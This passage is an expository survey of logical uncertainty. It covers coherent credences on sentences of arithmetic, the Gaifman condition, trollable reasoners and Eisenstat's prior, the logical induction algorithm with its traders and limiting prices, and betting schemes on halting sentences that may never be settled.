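The credence in a sentence is the probability that the process ever keeps it. These credences are coherent. A theorem never contradicts the sentences kept so far and has the same positive chance of being drawn each time, so the process eventually keeps it with probability 1. If A and B exclude each other, the process never keeps both. If it keeps "A or B", it can't keep both "not A" and "not B", so it eventually keeps at least one of A and B.

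The results depend on the language's notation. In a version that Jeremy Hahn describes, a sentence of length n has a weight proportional to 2^(−n). Suppose C is an independent statement of length 10, and "not C" has length 11. If no other sentence bore on C, C would get a credence of 2/3, because it is twice as likely as "not C" to come up first. In a language where "not C" is one symbol shorter than C, C would get 1/3. Many other sentences do bear on C, and their lengths also depend on the notation.

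*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) puts the weights directly on models. In a simplified form of the construction, we list all the sentences that hold in at least one model of PA and choose one such model for each. The model chosen for the i-th sentence gets probability 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1.

Every sentence on the list gets a positive credence, since it holds at least in the model chosen for it. Hutter and colleagues want this because no amount of evidence can raise a credence of 0. But the choice of models is arbitrary. If the first sentence on the list is compatible with both C and "not C", choosing a different model for that sentence alone can change the credence in C by 1/2.

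Hutter and colleagues also discuss narrowing the choice with the principle of minimum relative entropy. Among the distributions that fit what the reasoner already believes, it selects the one that departs least from a starting distribution, which the reasoner still has to choose.

### Why no program computes coherent credences

Suppose a program could calculate credences coherent with PA to any desired accuracy. We could then sort sentences by calculating each credence to within 1/4 and answering "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Theorems of PA would all get "yes" because they have credence 1, and sentences that PA refutes would all get "no" because they have credence 0. Independent sentences could get either answer.

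No program can sort sentences in this way. Suppose there were one, S, that always answers. Build a program q that takes a program p as its input and asks S about the sentence "p returns 0 when its input is p". If S answers "yes", q returns 1, and if S answers "no", q returns 0. Now run q on q:

- If q returns 0, PA proves "q returns 0 when its input is q", because PA can prove the result of any calculation that finishes. S must then have answered "yes", so q returned 1.
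- If q returns 1, PA refutes the same sentence. S must then have answered "no", so q returned 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so S doesn't exist. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences of PA computably inseparable. This is a stronger result than that no program decides which sentences are theorems, because S could give either answer on each independent sentence.

Demski's process runs into this obstacle at the second step, where it has to discard contradictions that no program can always recognise. Demski gives an algorithm that approximates the process anyway. The algorithm builds many random theories and spends a limited time on each, looking for contradictions and removing sentences that cause them. It then counts how many of the theories contain C and how many contain "not C". As the time limit rises, the share containing C approaches the correct credence, but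 the algorithm can't compute how close it is at any stage.

Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that any program, even with access to coin tosses, has probability 0 of printing a completion of PA. This isn't obvious, because PA has infinitely many completions, any of which would do, and tossing a coin forever produces, with probability 1, a sequence that no ordinary program could print.

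Their theorem follows from inseparability. Suppose a coin-tossing program had a positive chance of success. By Lebesgue's density theorem, its chance would rise above 3/4 after some finite series of results. Another program could then sort any sentence by starting from those results and simulating all the ways the later tosses could go, in parallel, until runs with a total probability above 1/3 have given the sentence the same label, "true" or "false". This always happens, because runs with a total probability above 3/4 eventually label the sentence one way or the other. A theorem gets "false" only in unsuccessful runs, whose total probability is below 1/4, so the program labels it "true". In the same way, it labels a refutable sentence "false". The program would therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which inseparability rules out.

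*Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) gives a stronger result. The chance of printing the first n truth values of any completion falls towards 0 as n grows, and a program can calculate a limit on how slowly it falls.

### The Gaifman condition

A coherent reasoner can also be certain of every individual case of a "for every" statement without being certain of the statement itself. Suppose ZF is consistent. Then a coherent reasoner is certain, for each ordinary number n, that the ZF machine has not halted within n steps, but can still have a credence of only 0.7 that it never halts. The other 0.3 goes to models in which the machine halts at a nonstandard step.

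The Gaifman condition removes this gap. It requires the credence in "for every n, A(n)" to be the limit of the credences in "A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)" as n grows. This is analogous to the ω-rule, which lets a proof conclude "for every n, A(n)" from all the instances A(0), A(1), and so on. For the ZF machine, the credences in these finite conjunctions are all 1, so the credence that it never halts must also be 1.

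For pure arithmetic, the condition leaves no uncertainty. It gives every true Π1 statement credence 1, and therefore every false one credence 0. The credence in a statement of the form "there is an x such that…" must then be the limit, as n grows, of the credence that one of the first n numbers works. This limit is 1 if some number works and 0 otherwise. Repeating the argument at each level of the arithmetical hierarchy gives credence 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

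Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses this to show that no formula of arithmetic can define credences that satisfy the condition. By comparison, a formula can define the set of programs that halt, although no program computes that set. If credences need only respect what PA proves, some formulas define such credences, but no program computes them.

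The condition makes more sense for statements about the world. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, add empirical statements such as "toss n came up heads" to the language and treat the arithmetic as settled. The condition then helps a reasoner learn from experience. Once the first n cases of a generalisation have come out true, the updated credence in the generalisation is its original credence divided by the original credence that all n cases would be true. Hutter and colleagues point out that this ratio approaches 1 as n grows exactly when the generalisation began with a positive credence and satisfies the Gaifman condition.

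Gaifman and Snir knew that their credences gave a definition of arithmetical truth, so they measured the complexity of only the credences on simple combinations of empirical statements, which determine all the other credences. By that measure, many distributions used in statistics are computable. They also proved that giving positive credence to wider classes of hypotheses requires credences that are harder to define. Mercier and colleagues object that the simple combinations contain almost no arithmetic, although arithmetic was included to express richer hypotheses.

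The Gaifman condition also conflicts with giving positive credence to every consistent sentence. "The ZF machine halts" holds in some models of PA, but the condition gives it credence 0. Hutter and colleagues resolve the conflict by restricting their list of sentences and their choice of models. They use only models in which, whenever a "for every" statement fails, it fails for something the language can name. In such a model of PA, a machine can't halt at a nonstandard step, because the language has no name for that step.

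### Certainty about Π1 statements has a cost

A more modest aim is to satisfy the condition only for Π1 statements, and only in the limit. The reasoner would keep revising its computable credences, and its credence in each true statement of the form "this program never halts" would approach 1. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013 that this condition and some plausible coherence properties force arbitrarily low limiting credences in some short true Π2 statements, which are one level higher.

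Low credences are unavoidable. Suppose the Π2 statement "program p halts on every input" is false. Then p runs forever on some input, say 17. "p never halts on input 17" is a true Π1 statement, so its credence approaches 1, and the credence in "p halts on every input" must approach 0.

Suppose that whenever "p halts on every input" is true, its credence settles at 1/100 or higher. We could then guess "true" whenever the credence is above 1/200 and "false" otherwise. For every program p, the guess would change only finitely many times and end up correct. No algorithm can do this for Π2 statements, although one can for ordinary halting, by guessing "never halts" until the program stops. So the credence of some true statement must settle below 1/100, and the same argument works with any other positive number in place of 1/100.

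Demski's prior avoids this result because it doesn't assign probability 1 to every true Π1 statement. "The ZF machine halts" could be the first sentence the process keeps, so the prior gives it positive probability even if ZF is consistent.

### Steering a reasoner with true theorems

A program can calculate credences that respect only the Boolean rules for "and", "or" and "not". It treats "every x equals itself" as an unanalysed unit, so it may assign probabilities below 1 to theorems that depend on the meaning of "every". The natural way to improve such credences is to update them by Bayes's rule each time someone proves a theorem. But a person who chooses which theorems to reveal can, without revealing anything false, push the program's credence in an undecided sentence as low or as high as they like. *An Untrollable Mathematician* calls a reasoner with this weakness trollable.

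Assume that the credences are exact fractions and that every sentence without a Boolean contradiction has a positive credence. Let x be the undecided sentence, such as "Antihydra halts". The person starts by finding a theorem t whose credence, given x, is at most 1/2. Such a theorem exists, because otherwise every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. Comparing these credences with 1/2 would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

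The person then reveals "x implies t". This is a theorem, because t is. Suppose the credences before the update are:

| | t true | t false |
|---|---|---|
| x true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x false | 0.30 | 0.20 |

"x implies t" rules out only the case where x is true and t is false. This leaves a probability of 0.25 for x and 0.50 for "not x", so the odds of x fall from 1:1 to 1:2, and the credence in x falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In general, each such theorem leaves at most half of the probability of x and all of the probability of "not x", so it at least halves the odds of x.

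The updated credences meet the same assumptions, so the person can repeat the step with a new theorem. Starting from even odds, the credence in x can be no higher than this:

| Theorems revealed | Odds on x | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1:2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1:4 | 20% |
| 3 | 1:8 | 11% |
| 5 | 1:32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1:1,024 | 0.1% |

The person can raise the credence again by revealing theorems of the form "not x implies t". Alternating between the two kinds of theorem can make the credence swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. This also works on sentences that PA will eventually prove or refute, so a credence can be badly wrong until then.

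Each update looks reasonable. The Banach–Tarski theorem uses the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Someone who finds this hard to believe might sensibly become less confident in the axiom. The trick works because t is true whether or not x is, and the person reveals the implication without revealing t. If the reasoner in the example had learned t itself, the credence in x would have fallen only from 0.50 to 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45.

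Updating on "t is provable" instead of on t doesn't solve the problem, according to *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner still ignores that someone selected each theorem. Similarly, ten red balls from an urn are good evidence that most of the balls are red if someone drew them at random, but not if someone picked out red ones to show.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that limits this kind of manipulation by modeling the order of the announcements. It gives every sentence a fixed positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Like Demski's process, it draws sentences one at a time and discards those that contradict earlier ones, but it checks only for Boolean contradictions, which a program can always find. The reasoner treats the resulting sequence as a model of the order in which someone will announce true sentences.

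When the n-th announcement arrives, the reasoner updates on "this sentence came n-th". The chance of each draw depends only on the sentences before it, so updating means continuing the random process from the list announced so far. The credence in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the continuation. A program can calculate this probability to any accuracy.

This keeps the credence within fixed bounds. Suppose x has weight 1/1,000 and "not x" has weight 1/2,000. As long as the announcements don't settle x by Boolean logic, the next draw is x with probability at least 1/1,000 and "not x" with probability at least 1/2,000. So the credence in x stays between 0.1% and 99.95%. Announcing "x implies t" can still lower it, because a later draw of "not t" would now rule out x, but even a million such announcements can't lower it below 0.1%.

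The credence in x also converges, even if no announcement ever settles x. We can show this by choosing a finite set of sentences that includes x and is so large that the sentences outside it have a total weight of 1/100,000. In any continuation of the process, x is at least 100 times as likely to come up next as all the outside sentences together, so there is a probability of about 99% or more that the process settles x before it draws any outside sentence. The sentences in the finite set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the announcements eventually stop ruling out new combinations. After that, new announcements can change the credence in x by only about 1%. A larger finite set makes this figure as small as we like.

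The limit depends on which sentences someone eventually announces, but not on their order. If the announcements include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA. Computable credences can thus approach a coherent limit through Bayesian updating, although they are not coherent at any single stage.

The protection is weak for most sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 1,000 sentences can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. If a sentence 100 symbols long has a weight of about 2^(−100), the lower bound on its credence is about 10^(−30), which is hardly better than no bound. The reasoner also never learns how the announcer chooses. Even after the announcer has selected a long series of theorems to count against x, the reasoner still expects the next announcement to come from the original random process.

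Drawing sentences one by one is also a poor way to capture patterns. *Inductive Coherence* describes a variant of Demski's process that draws programs instead. Each program can print infinitely many sentences, and the process accepts them together if they are consistent with the theory so far. This gives some infinite patterns a positive probability as a whole. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* looks for a similar change to Eisenstat's prior.

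Credences that converge to a coherent limit can still be useless along the way. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm could give a statement about a calculation arbitrary credences until it finished the calculation, then switch to 0 or 1, and its limit would be just as coherent. They therefore also require the credences to reflect certain kinds of pattern whenever a fast program can find them, even when the proofs are too long to complete in time. They show that the variant which draws programs meets this requirement. Logical induction also reaches a coherent limit, using bets instead.

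## Logical induction: credences that cannot be exploited without limit

A classic argument for the laws of probability treats credences as betting odds. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a sentence should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s argued that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, another bettor can make money whatever happens by trading a combination of these tickets with them.

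This standard is too strict for any finite reasoner to meet on mathematical sentences, because a bettor who knows a proof that the reasoner hasn't found can make a sure profit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes the standard in two ways. It considers only betting strategies that a program can calculate quickly, and it requires only that no such strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. The paper then gives a program whose credences meet the relaxed standard.

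### Shares, traders and worlds

Each day, the reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price is the reasoner's credence. A separate program, called the deductive process, gradually publishes theorems. In the standard example, by day n it has published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

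A trader is a program that chooses how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day. It must compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. The strategy can depend on all past and present prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

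The continuity rule prevents a paradox. We can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 0.50. A trader that bought it at every price below 0.50 and sold it at every other price would profit whatever the reasoner did. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. If there is one such sentence for each day, a logical inductor's price on day n for that day's sentence approaches 0.50 as n grows.

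Some shares never pay out because PA never settles the sentence, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings within "worlds", each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is propositionally consistent with the theorems published so far if it labels them all true and obeys the Boolean rules for "and", "or" and "not". This definition treats a "for every" sentence as an unanalysed unit, as Eisenstat's prior does, so a program can check any finite part of a world. Many of these worlds are impossible, and later theorems will rule them out.

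A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares, which can differ from world to world. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and, for each day, all worlds propositionally consistent with the theorems published by then. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

### An example with one trader

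Let H be the sentence "the machine that searches ZF for a contradiction halts". Suppose the reasoner prices H at 0.30 and "not H" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share of each every day, paying 80 cents per pair. In every propositionally consistent world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so each pair is worth $1.

| Days | Cash | Net worth if H is true | Net worth if H is false |
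|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 10 | −$8 | $2 | $2 |
| 1,000 | −$800 | $200 | $200 |

The trader exploits these prices, although PA never proves or refutes H.

The reasoner can prevent this by anticipating the trader's orders. Suppose the prices of H and "not H" are p and q, and the trader buys s = 1 − p − q shares of each (or sells, if s is negative). The trader gains s × (1 − p − q) = s² in every world. At prices of 0.30 and 0.50, the trader buys 0.2 shares of each and gains 4 cents. The trader gains nothing only if p + q = 1.

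We can find such prices by adding to each price the number of shares ordered, cutting off the result at 0 and 1, and looking for prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. Repeating the adjustment doesn't always find them. Here it moves the prices from 0.30 and 0.50 to 0.50 and 0.70, and then back again. But it leaves any pair that adds up to 1 unchanged, such as 0.30 and 0.70. This trader therefore forces the two prices to add up to 1 but has no influence on the probability assigned to H.

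### The algorithm

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. The theorem applies to any continuous adjustment of finitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and this adjustment is continuous because the traders' orders vary continuously with the prices. If a trader buys a sentence at the unchanged prices, that sentence must already cost $1, since otherwise the adjustment would raise its price. If the trader sells, the price must be $0. Neither trade can make a profit in any world.

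The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars in every world. The gains from all days then add up to less than $1.

This deals with one trader. To deal with all of them, Garrabrant and colleagues combine every polynomial-time trader into a single fund:

1. List all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stop any program that exceeds its limit. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
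2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy scales down any order that could make it lose more than its budget in a world that is still consistent.
3. Multiply the orders of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add up all the orders. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the sum computable.

The copies can lose at most $2 in total, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. So if any trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would bring the fund unlimited gains, and the other copies together could cancel at most $2. But the reasoner sets prices at which the fund gains less than $1 in total, so no trader exploits them.

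### Where the prices end up

From here on, the base theory is PA, and we assume that PA is sound.

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If a price instead kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, gaining at least 20 cents per cycle and never holding more than one share.

The limiting prices are coherent with PA. For example, if a theorem's price settled at 0.90, a trader could gain about 10 cents a day by buying it once the deductive process had published the theorem. By Gaifman's theorem, the limit corresponds to a probability distribution over models of PA. No program computes this limit, or any other credences coherent with PA.

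The limit is also non-dogmatic, meaning that it is above 0 for every sentence that PA doesn't refute and below 1 for every sentence that PA doesn't prove. If the price of an unrefuted sentence approached 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares. Because PA never refutes the sentence, there is always a consistent world in which each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the prices.

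A stronger version bounds the limiting price using the sentence's prefix complexity κ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. If PA doesn't refute the sentence, the limit is at least C × 2^(−κ), and if PA doesn't prove it, the limit is at most 1 − C × 2^(−κ). The constant C is positive and the same for all sentences, but the theorem doesn't give its value.

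A 3,000-bit program should easily be enough to print "Antihydra halts". If PA can't settle whether Antihydra halts, this bound means the limiting credence that it does is at least C × 10^(−904). That is far above the coin model's 10^(−28,723,042,565) unless C is extraordinarily small.

We can't tell from these results when a price will be close to its limit. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, so we could set every price to 0 for the first billion days and all the theorems would still hold.

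There is also no computable limit on the waiting time that works for all theorems. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if PA proves it. We could then decide whether PA proves a given sentence by running two searches at once. The first is for a proof. The second is for a margin and a day after the calculated one when the price is outside that margin, which would show that PA doesn't prove the sentence. If PA doesn't prove it, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no program can calculate the waiting times.

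### What the prices predict about halting

The more distinctive results are about prices at finite stages, specifically the price on day n of the n-th sentence in a list, which may be long before PA can settle that sentence. A program must be able to write down the n-th sentence in polynomial time, but the machines the sentences describe can run for any length of time.

In the table, "machine n" is the n-th machine on such a list, running on a given input, and f is any computable function, however fast it grows.

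| Result | Condition | What the price on day n approaches | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of halting patterns | Every machine on the list halts | 1 for "machine n halts" | How to sort a list that mixes halting and endless machines |
| Learning of provable non-halting patterns | PA proves, for each machine, that it never halts | 0 for "machine n halts" | What happens if PA has no such proofs |
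| Learning not to anticipate halting | No machine on the list halts, whether or not PA can prove it | 0 for "machine n halts within f(n) steps" | Whether the price of "machine n halts" becomes low |
| Belief in finitistic consistency | PA is consistent | 1 for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" | Whether the price of "PA is consistent" becomes high |

In each case, the error eventually falls below any margin we choose and stays there, but the theorem doesn't say after how many days.

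The proof of the first result shows how prices can rise before the deductive process produces a proof. Suppose the price of "machine n halts" is below 0.90 on day n for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share on such a day, wait until PA's proof appears, and then do the same with a later machine. Each purchase eventually gains at least 10 cents, even if the proof takes a billion years to appear, and the trader never holds more than one unsettled share. To prevent this exploitation, the price of "machine n halts" on day n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proof has not yet appeared.

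The results matter in combination. A reasoner could satisfy the first by giving every sentence a price of 1, and the last by assuming that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But logical inductors also detect inconsistency early. If a polynomial-time program lists inconsistent theories, the price of "theory n is inconsistent" on day n approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are much too long to find by day n.

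No result guarantees that prices will separate the true sentences in a mixed list from the false ones. A weaker guarantee covers sentences that PA can prove or disprove but whose truth looks random. Suppose that a share p of the sentences are true, and that no polynomial-time strategy, even one that uses the prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list in which a different share is true. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows.

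For example, take the simplified Antihydra sequence 8, 12, 18, 27 and so on, and let sentence n be "the number after 2^n steps is odd". If odd and even are equally common among these numbers and no such strategy can do better than chance, the prices approach 1/2. This supports the coin model's prediction for individual steps, but it doesn't give a probability that the run ever halts.

### The ZF machine

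Suppose ZF is consistent, so the machine that searches it for a contradiction runs forever. Choose any computable function f, such as f(n) = 2^n or one that grows much faster. As n increases, a logical inductor's credence on day n that the ZF machine halts within f(n) steps approaches 0. PA could refute each of these sentences by simulating the run, but the inductor lowers its credence without needing that simulation.

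PA neither proves nor refutes H, "the ZF machine halts", so by non-dogmatism the price of H converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

The two prices differ because a trader could exploit a price that stayed at 0.20 for sentences of the form "the ZF machine halts within f(n) steps". On day n, the trader sells a share of this sentence for 20 cents. When PA eventually refutes the sentence, the share is worth nothing in any remaining world and the trader keeps the 20 cents. It can then sell a share of a later sentence in the same way, making unlimited gains without ever having more than one unsettled share.

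Now suppose the trader sells one share of H for 20 cents every day. After 1,000 days it has $200 in cash. In worlds where H is false, this is all profit. In worlds where H is true, the trader owes $1,000, so its net worth is −$800. PA never refutes H, so it never rules out these worlds, and the possible loss keeps growing. Although the trader will never have to pay anyone, it doesn't exploit the prices, because its possible net worth has no lower limit.

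The limiting prices are coherent, so the limiting price of H is the total weight they assign to models in which the machine halts at a nonstandard step. The deductive process never rules these models out.

Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable sequence of credences can both approach a coherent limit and give every true Π1 statement a limiting credence of 1. Logical inductors are computable and their prices approach a coherent limit, so some true statements of the form "this program never halts" have limiting prices below 1.

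A stronger base theory does change the result for this one machine. For every sentence A, we can calculate a price conditional on "not H" by dividing the price of "A and not H" by the price of "not H" and capping the result at 1. These conditional prices form a logical inductor over PA plus "the ZF machine never halts", and the conditional price of H approaches 0. But we have to supply this axiom ourselves, and it leaves other machines undecided.

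### Expected values when a term may have none

A reasoner may need to estimate a number rather than the probability that a sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula X(v) for which PA proves that exactly one number v satisfies it. The number can be unknown, such as one tenth of the 10^100th digit of π.

If PA proves that the value lies between 0 and 1, the reasoner's expectation of X on day n is the average of the prices of n sentences:

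E(X) = (1/n) × [price of "X > 0" + price of "X > 1/n" + … + price of "X > (n − 1)/n"].

On day 4, for example, prices of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" give an expectation of 2.2/4 = 0.55.

The average of the "greater than" prices always lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying each possible range of values by its price and adding up the results could give a total greater than 1, because early prices can be incoherent and several ranges could have prices near 1.

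The definition depends on PA proving that exactly one number satisfies the formula, because "X > 1/2" abbreviates "every number that satisfies the formula is greater than 1/2". If no number satisfied the formula, this sentence would be true for lack of counterexamples, as would "X > 3/4" and all the others, so the expectation would approach 1 even though the term had no value. If both 0.2 and 0.8 satisfied the formula, "X > 1/2" and "X ≤ 1/2" would both be false.

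"The output of program p" is therefore not a logically uncertain variable unless PA proves that p halts with exactly one output. We can fix this by assigning a value to the case where p never halts. For example, "1 if the ZF machine halts, and 0 otherwise" is a logically uncertain variable because PA proves that exactly one of these cases holds. Its expectation approaches the limiting price of H, which is above 0.

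The choice of variable affects how much the nonstandard models matter. Let X be 1/t if the ZF machine halts after t steps, and 0 if it never halts. PA again proves that X has exactly one value. "X > 0" is equivalent to H and keeps a positive price, but it contributes only 1/n of that price to the expectation. Every other sentence in the average means that the machine halts within some ordinary number of steps, and the prices of these sentences approach 0. The expectation of X therefore approaches 0. In a nonstandard model where the machine halts, 1/t is smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, so it counts as 0 under the definition.

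### How much depends on arbitrary choices

The algorithm's prices depend on the order in which it lists the traders and tries fractions. Changing this order can't affect the limiting price of a sentence that PA proves or refutes, but it can affect the limiting price of H. The theorems imply only that this price is above 0 and below 1, by margins that involve an unknown constant.

We can't remove the dependence by averaging the limits of two logical inductors. Each inductor is a program, so there are only countably many of them, but we can weight an average in uncountably many ways. Most such averages therefore aren't the limit of any logical inductor, as a discussion in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* points out.

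One reply is that every Bayesian has to start with some prior. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, for example, gives more weight to shorter programs, so its weights depend on the choice of programming language, but only up to a constant factor. Something similar may be true here. *what are universal inductors again* describes a variant that starts without any theory of arithmetic and adopts PA or ZF by conditioning on its theorems. *universal inductors* leaves open whether the limits of any two such inductors must agree up to a constant factor. Even if they do, a constant factor could separate a credence of 0.001 in H from one of 0.5.

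The choice of polynomial time matters less. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, if we keep only the prices from a sparse enough sequence of days, an ordinary logical inductor becomes one that exponential-time traders can't exploit. The limiting prices stay the same, so allowing these stronger traders doesn't settle H either.

The running time is a more practical problem. The algorithm finds prices by trial and error and checks them in every relevant world. Orders involving 300 sentences can require checking 2^300 combinations of truth values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The program also cannot be directed at a chosen question, such as whether Antihydra halts. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

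They compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which no program can carry out exactly but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest trying a small market of simple traders in a limited area of mathematics, but leave open whether this would work well. Logical induction still serves as a reference point. Programs that search for a proof within a fixed limit distinguish only between "proved" and "not proved", and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction to mathematicians as one answer to this weakness.

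A faster algorithm would not remove the main difficulty with the ZF machine. Mathematicians have good reasons to expect that the machine never halts, but a trader who sells H for those reasons can never close the bet with a profit in every world. The limiting price of H therefore needn't reflect how strong those reasons are.

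## Bets on sentences that no observation will settle

Logical induction treats a credence as a betting price. In the standard bet, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone who pays 70 cents for a $1 ticket on a sentence gains 30 cents if the sentence is true and loses 70 cents if it is false. But if the sentence is "Antihydra never halts" and nobody ever proves it, the buyer loses the 70 cents even if the sentence is true, and it is unclear what the price measures.

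### Bets that pay only when someone finds out

In *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, Weatherson (2001) accepts that a ticket on A becomes worth $1 only when someone learns that A is true. The payment includes interest from the day of purchase, so that a long wait doesn't lower the ticket's price.

Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that someone will discover that Antihydra halts, and a 40% chance that someone will prove that it never halts. You might then pay 1 cent for a ticket on the first sentence and 40 cents for a ticket on the second. By the usual argument for the laws of probability, these prices are wrong, because one of the sentences must be true and so the two tickets together should be worth $1. But you also think there is a 59% chance that nobody will ever find out, in which case neither ticket will pay. As the philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out, the usual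 argument depends on the assumption that a bet on "A or not A" is sure to win.

Weatherson keeps the rule that the credence in A plus the credence in B equals the credence in "A or B" plus the credence in "A and B". But the credence in "A or not A" can be below 1, because these credences follow intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" has to prove A or prove B.

In ordinary mathematics, we can prove "A or not A" without knowing which is true. So if a ticket on "A or B" pays as soon as someone proves that sentence, the ticket can pay when separate tickets on A and B do not. The usual addition rule says that if A and B exclude each other, their credences add up to exactly the credence in "A or B". With tickets like these, according to *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, they only have to add up to no more than that. Logical induction keeps the full rule by valuing a share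 in A plus a share in "not A" at $1, even if nobody ever settles A.

The price of a ticket that pays on discovery reflects the probability of discovery, which can differ from the probability that the sentence is true. *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025) describes a betting scheme in which Alice stakes 50 coins that Bob will have no proof of a sentence by a deadline, and Bob stakes 10 that he will. These stakes imply a probability of 10/60, or 1/6, that Bob will have a proof. The other 5/6 covers the cases where the sentence is false, where it is true but unprovable, and where Bob is too slow, so it is not the probability that the sentence is false.

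### Tickets on halting and on never halting

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh look for tickets whose payout depends on the sentence itself rather than on whether a particular theory proves it. They want traders to trust a theory such as PA because relying on it makes money, but that can't be tested if the payouts themselves depend on what PA proves.

Two kinds of sentence are fairly easy. For a verifiable sentence, the issuer of the ticket pays the holder $1 when someone confirms it. For a falsifiable sentence, the issuer pays $1 at once, and the holder returns it if someone refutes the sentence. For a single machine, the two tickets are worth:

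| | Ticket on "it halts" | Ticket on "it never halts" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the machine is running | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| After it halts | $1 | $0 | $1 |

The pair is worth $1 at every moment, so the two prices should add up to $1 even if nobody ever learns what the machine does.

But the second ticket involves credit. Someone who buys a new ticket on "the ZF machine never halts" every day for 80 cents, and receives $1 each time, is in the same position as the trader who sells a logical inductor a share in "the ZF machine halts" for 20 cents a day. The gains grow, but so does the amount the buyer would owe if the machine halted. If the issuers make the buyer keep that amount in reserve, the buyer can't use any of the money received. Paying in advance pushes the price of the true sentence towards $1 only if the issuers let holders spend money they might have to return.

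### An infinite grid

Neither ticket works for "every program on this list halts" if the list is infinite. This is a Π2 sentence, like "there are infinitely many primes", so no finite search can confirm or refute it. A ticket that pays only on confirmation would never pay, even if the sentence were true. If the dollar were instead paid in advance and returned only on refutation, the holder would keep it even if the sentence were false.

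Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh picture such a sentence as an infinite grid of black and white squares. Each program has a row, and square t in that row is black if the program is still running after t steps. A program that never halts has an all-black row, so the sentence "every program halts" is true exactly when no row is all black.

We could try to pay for the opposite sentence, "there is an all-black row", by looking at a larger corner of the grid each day. On day t, the holder has $1 if some row is black all the way across the first t rows and columns, and otherwise gives it back. Suppose program n is still running after n steps but halts at the next one:

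| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | ■ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Program 2 | ■ | ■ | □ | □ | □ |
| Program 3 | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ | □ |
| Program 4 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ |
| Program 5 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ |

On day 4, row 4 is black all the way across the corner. On day 5, the same is true of row 5, and so on. The holder keeps the dollar forever, even though every program halts.

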